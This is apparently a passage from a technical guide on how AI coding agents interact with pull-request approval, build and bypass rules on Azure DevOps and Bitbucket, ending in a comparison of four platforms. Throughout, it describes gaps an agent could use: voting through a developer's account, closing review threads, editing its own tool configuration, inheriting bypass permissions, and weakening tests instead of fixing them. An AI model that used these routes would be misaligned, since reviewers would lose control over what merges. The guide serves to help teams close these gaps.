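An agent can work in Azure DevOps as a service principal, an identity that represents an application. According to Microsoft's *Use service principals and managed identities in Azure DevOps*, an administrator adds the service principal to the organization much like a person, with a license and permissions. It can join groups and teams, but it can't sign in through the website, and its access tokens expire after an hour.

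Cognition's coding agent, Devin, can connect this way. According to Cognition's *Azure DevOps (Service Principal)*, the customer's first approval of the application gives Devin no access to code. An administrator then adds the application to the organization, typically in the contributors' group, and chooses which repositories Devin can access. Devin can push code and open pull requests but has no access to builds or work items. Cognition says Devin's pull requests must follow the same branch policies as anyone else's.

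If Ruth asks Devin for the tax fix, the service principal is presumably the requestor, so Ruth's vote can meet a one-approval minimum, as with other bot authors. The company could require two approvals. A team of two could instead name Ruth and Daniel as required reviewers for every file and let the pull request creator's vote satisfy that policy. Every pull request would then need both votes, whichever account opened it, but the team couldn't merge anything while one of them was away.

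An agent can also use a developer's account. Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, which connects AI assistants to the platform, signs in as the developer. The tools Microsoft listed during the preview can create a pull request, add or remove reviewers, and cast a vote. If Ruth's assistant opens the pull request, Ruth is the requestor and Daniel has to approve. But Daniel's assistant could cast his vote, and Azure DevOps would presumably record it as his, as GitHub recorded agents' approvals as Manji's at Bashi.

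A developer can restrict the server to reading, or to a chosen list of tools, in the assistant's configuration file. However, Microsoft's instructions for one editor put that file in the repository, where an agent that edits code may be able to change it. The hosted version became generally available in August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026). Claude Code and Cursor couldn't yet connect to it, but they could use the version that runs on a developer's computer, which also accepts a personal access token.

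The broadest of these tokens are global tokens, which work in every organization their owner belongs to. Microsoft said they were due to stop working on 1 December 2026. A team that has to replace one could give its agent a service principal instead.

Developers can also use GitHub's Copilot from Azure Boards, the planning tool in Azure DevOps, by opening a work item and selecting "Create a pull request with Copilot". GitHub lists the steps from work item to draft pull request. The code must be on GitHub, and people review it there (Microsoft, 2025). GitHub's rules therefore determine whether the change can be merged, and Azure branch policies don't apply. GitHub probably treats the person who selects the command as the requester, since it has applied its rule to anyone who asks Copilot to create a pull request. A team should confirm this with a harmless change, because someone else may have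 written the work item that Copilot follows.

### Whether software's vote counts

Copilot code review in Azure Repos has been available to all Azure DevOps customers since August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos (public preview)* (2026). Copilot can comment but can't approve or request changes, so it can't satisfy a reviewer policy or block a merge, as InfoQ's *Copilot Code Review Reaches Azure Repos, Billed Per Review* (2026) explains. Less than a week after the Azure release, GitHub began letting Copilot's approvals count on its own platform, so a company that uses both has to remember that Copilot has different powers on each.

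Copilot's comments might still hold up a merge indirectly, because Azure DevOps has a policy that requires people to resolve all comments first, and it may include Copilot's. But the MCP server has a tool for updating comment threads, so an agent using Ruth's account might be able to close them.

Administrators can have Copilot review each new pull request automatically, but it doesn't review later commits unless somebody asks. If an agent opens a small pull request and then adds to it, Copilot may therefore have reviewed only the first revision. One customer complained to Microsoft that when a review was repeated, Copilot often made new comments on unrelated code that it could have commented on the first time. If that is common, a review without comments is weak evidence that the code is sound.

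An organization can run only five reviews at once, so a burst of pull requests from agents would have to queue. The cost doesn't appear until two days later, and a budget only sends a warning.

It is less clear whether a service principal's vote can count. *User assigned managed identity cannot approve pull-request on behalf of team* (Mathiasen, 2025) describes an attempt to build a bot that approved pull requests. The bot used a managed identity, which is a service principal whose credentials Azure manages. Mathiasen couldn't add the bot as a reviewer. When it tried to approve for a team it belonged to, Azure DevOps did not let it record a vote "for someone else".

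Nobody answered the question, and the error is inconclusive because the request may have named the team as the voter. In that case, Azure DevOps rejected only an attempt to vote in another's name. Microsoft says any member of a required group can approve on the group's behalf and service principals can join groups, and its description of the policies doesn't exclude service principals. A company that wants only people's votes to count should test whether a service principal's approval counts, and check who belongs to its reviewer groups.

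### Builds and bypasses in Azure DevOps

A build validation policy starts a build, usually with tests, when somebody opens a pull request or pushes to it. If the policy is required, the build must succeed before the pull request can merge. Administrators can make a successful build expire as soon as main changes, after a set number of hours, or never. Immediate expiry is the safest, but developers on a busy branch may spend a lot of time waiting for new builds.

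Administrators can also set the build to start manually. This resembles GitHub's workflow hold, but Microsoft doesn't say that a person has to start the build, and its MCP server includes a tool for running pipelines. The setting controls only the build the policy requires. Many teams build every branch after each push, so an agent's code may run before a pull request exists.

Azure Pipelines, the build service, can be set to wait for a team member's comment before testing a pull request. Teams can now limit this requirement to pull requests from forks, in which case an agent working on a branch of the main repository wouldn't have to wait. Azure Pipelines also builds code from other platforms, so a team should check that the option is available for its own repositories.

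Two permissions let someone bypass branch policies, one when merging a pull request and the other when pushing directly to the branch. Administrators can grant either to a person or a group, for one branch, one repository or a whole project. A service principal could presumably gain them by joining such a group, and an agent using a person's token may have whatever bypass permissions that person has. The pull request page still shows failed policies to a person with bypass permission, but they are only advisory.

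With auto-complete on, Azure DevOps merges a pull request once it satisfies every policy. Microsoft has added a repository setting that turns auto-complete on by default. If an agent then casts the last required vote through Daniel's account, Azure DevOps merges the pull request without anyone else acting.

### Bitbucket's merge checks

In Bitbucket Cloud, Atlassian calls the conditions for merging "merge checks." They can require a minimum number of approvals or successful builds, no change requests from reviewers, and no open tasks. Authors can approve their own pull requests, but those approvals don't count toward the minimum, according to Atlassian's *Suggest or require checks before a merge*.

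Whether a failed check stops anyone depends on the plan.

| Feature | Without Premium | With Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on approvals, requested changes, tasks and builds | Warning only | Can block the merge |
| Clear requested changes after a push | Available | Available |
| Clear approvals after a push | Not available | Available |
| Keep approvals if the diff hasn't changed | Not available | Available |

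On a cheaper plan, Ruth can dismiss a warning and merge the tax fix without Daniel's approval. An agent that merges through her account might not show her the warning. The Premium plan blocks the merge only if the customer selects "Prevent a merge with unresolved merge checks".

The second and third rows combine awkwardly without Premium, because a new push can clear Daniel's objection but not his approval. A team on a cheaper plan should leave the reset of requested changes off, so that an agent can't remove an objection by pushing another commit.

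Teams can also limit who may push to a branch and who may merge pull requests into it. Atlassian doesn't list these permissions among the Premium features, so a small team without Premium can use them to prevent an agent's own account from merging, but they won't block an agent that uses the login of someone who can merge.

None of the merge checks bars approval by the latest pusher, who can approve again even if the push cleared their earlier approval.

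Bitbucket can require approvals from default reviewers, the people a team normally wants on its pull requests. It has no check that requires every reviewer to approve, so Atlassian's *Merge checks comparison between Bitbucket server vs Bitbucket cloud* suggests making the necessary people default reviewers and requiring approvals from all of them.

This can prevent Ruth from approving a change she asked an agent to make. If Daniel is the only default reviewer and the check requires one default reviewer's approval, Ruth's approval isn't enough, whichever account opened the pull request. But Daniel could ask an agent for a change and approve it himself. Pull requests he wrote by hand presumably couldn't be merged, since an author's approval doesn't count.

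Atlassian's list has no check for approval by a code owner, so even if Bitbucket asks a file's owner for a review, the built-in checks apparently can't require that owner's approval. A team could write the rule itself, because Bitbucket accepts custom merge checks from apps. On Premium, a company can enforce these checks for one repository, a project or the whole workspace, according to Atlassian's *Set up and use custom merge checks*. For example, an app could block changes to the billing folder until Daniel approves. The company would then have to protect the app's code as carefully as the billing code, since anyone who can change the app can change the rule.

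### An app's approval that seemed not to count

In *How to add a app-user as a default reviewer?*, Kalinga (2026) described an automated job in Bitbucket that used a token to approve pull requests. The team's merge check required one approval from a default reviewer. Bitbucket showed the job's approval as coming from an app user called "auto-approval-token", and Kalinga asked how to make that user a default reviewer.

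A community member replied that default reviewers are generally ordinary users or groups, and that the check might not accept the app's approval even though Bitbucket had recorded it. The member suggested using a real service account with access to the repository. Kalinga doubted that such an account could approve through the API, and the thread ended there.

This evidence is thin because Kalinga didn't post a failed check, nobody from Atlassian replied, and the command in the post looks up pull requests instead of approving one. Still, the thread suggests that an approval visible on the page may not satisfy every rule. It doesn't show whether the app's approval would count toward the ordinary minimum, which doesn't require a default reviewer. If the suggested service account worked, Bitbucket would count an approval from software just because the software had a user account, as GitHub does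 with machine users.

### What Atlassian's Rovo Dev may do

Rovo Dev, Atlassian's coding agent, can open pull requests. In an example from Atlassian's *Generate and review pull requests with Rovo*, a developer gives it a task from Jira, Atlassian's planning tool, and a lead developer reviews and merges the result. The team chose this two-person process. Atlassian doesn't say in the example whose account opens the pull request, which on Bitbucket determines whether the first developer could have approved it alone.

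Rovo Dev can also run as a step in Bitbucket's automated jobs. In Atlassian's example, the agent analyzes tests that pass and fail unpredictably, writes a fix and opens a pull request. It's possible that no particular person asked for that change. The reviewer should check that the agent has fixed the cause and not just weakened the test.

Atlassian's automated reviewer, Code Reviewer (formerly Rovo Dev code review), works on Bitbucket and GitHub. It can't approve a pull request, even when everything looks good. Atlassian says in its *Webinar Q&A* that "a human reviewer has to do the final approval". But on a Bitbucket plan without Premium, a change can merge with no approval from anyone.

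By default, Code Reviewer runs only when the pull request's author starts it, according to Atlassian's *Trigger a code review*. If the author is a bot, the review may never start. Administrators can instead have it run on every new pull request or every commit. Each review uses credits from the company's shared allowance, and Atlassian planned to start charging for credits on 3 December 2026 (Atlassian's *How Code Reviewer uses Rovo credits*). Some companies may therefore prefer to keep the default.

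When a pull request links to a Jira task, Code Reviewer can check the code against the task's requirements. This can help catch work the agent forgot, but not a mistake in the task itself, such as Ruth's rule about rounding.

Code Reviewer skips lock files, which record the exact versions of a program's packages, and the .rovodev folder, which holds Code Reviewer's own instructions. A person therefore has to review an agent's changes to these files. Teams can't yet choose other files to exclude.

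A reviewer that only comments can also fail without anyone noticing. In a post on Atlassian's developer forum, *Rovo dev not doing anything as Bitbucket pull request review agent*, a developer described instructing Rovo Dev to open a task on every pull request, even if it found no problems, to show that a review had run. The developer reported that no review seemed to run. Asking for a task every time is still a good idea, because a pull request without comments looks the same whether the reviewer found nothing or never started. On Premium, findings that Code Reviewer filed as tasks could also block a merge if the team required all tasks to be closed first.

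### The four platforms in December 2026

The table is current as of 5 December 2026, though Microsoft's documentation of branch policies dates from April. Entries apply to an agent with its own account unless otherwise noted. "Open" marks points the documentation doesn't settle.

| | GitHub | GitLab | Azure DevOps | Bitbucket Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the requester approve an agent's change? | Not on Copilot's pull requests. Yes on those of other bots, though open for Claude and Codex started through GitHub | Not when a person starts an agent with composite identity, since that person is the author. Apparently yes for scheduled agents and ordinary service accounts | Apparently yes | Apparently yes. Open for Rovo Dev, whose author account isn't documented |
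| Can a bot's approval count? | Yes for machine users, and for Copilot if administrators allow it. Open for other companies' apps | Not GitLab Duo's. Open for other service accounts, but apparently yes | Not Copilot's. Open for service principals | Rovo Dev doesn't approve. Open for apps, but apparently not as default reviewers |
| Is approval by the latest pusher barred? | Optional | Optional, for everyone who added commits | Optional | No such merge check |
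| Are there path-based reviewers? | Yes, through CODEOWNERS or the required reviewer rule | Yes, through CODEOWNERS. Compulsory approval needs a paid plan | Yes, through automatically included reviewers | No built-in check requires them. A custom check could |
| Are workflows held for a person? | Yes by default for Copilot. Apparently not for other vendors' own apps | No. A job can be manual, but an agent can edit that out | Open. The required build can be manual, but perhaps software can start it | Open |
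| Who can bypass the rules? | Administrators by default under branch protection, or anyone on a ruleset's bypass list | By default, authors can change the approval rules on their own pull requests. Security policies can exempt chosen accounts | People and groups with a bypass permission | Without Premium, anyone who may merge. Open with Premium, though people with write access to the branch can apparently push to it directly |

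Requiring one approval doesn't guarantee the same thing on every platform, and the most important difference is how each treats the person behind the agent. GitLab excludes that person as an approver whenever it can identify who started the task, and GitHub does so for Copilot. On Azure DevOps and Bitbucket, teams have to set this up themselves, usually by requiring a second approval. Bitbucket teams also need the Premium plan to enforce the requirement, because without it even two required approvals produce only a warning. Azure DevOps has the most precise rules about late pushes and can require a particular person's vote, so it suits a company that wants a specific person to review its billing code. Of the four, only GitHub documents a way for its own AI reviewer to replace a colleague's approval. It is also the only one that, by default, holds its own agent's workflows until a person approves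 them.
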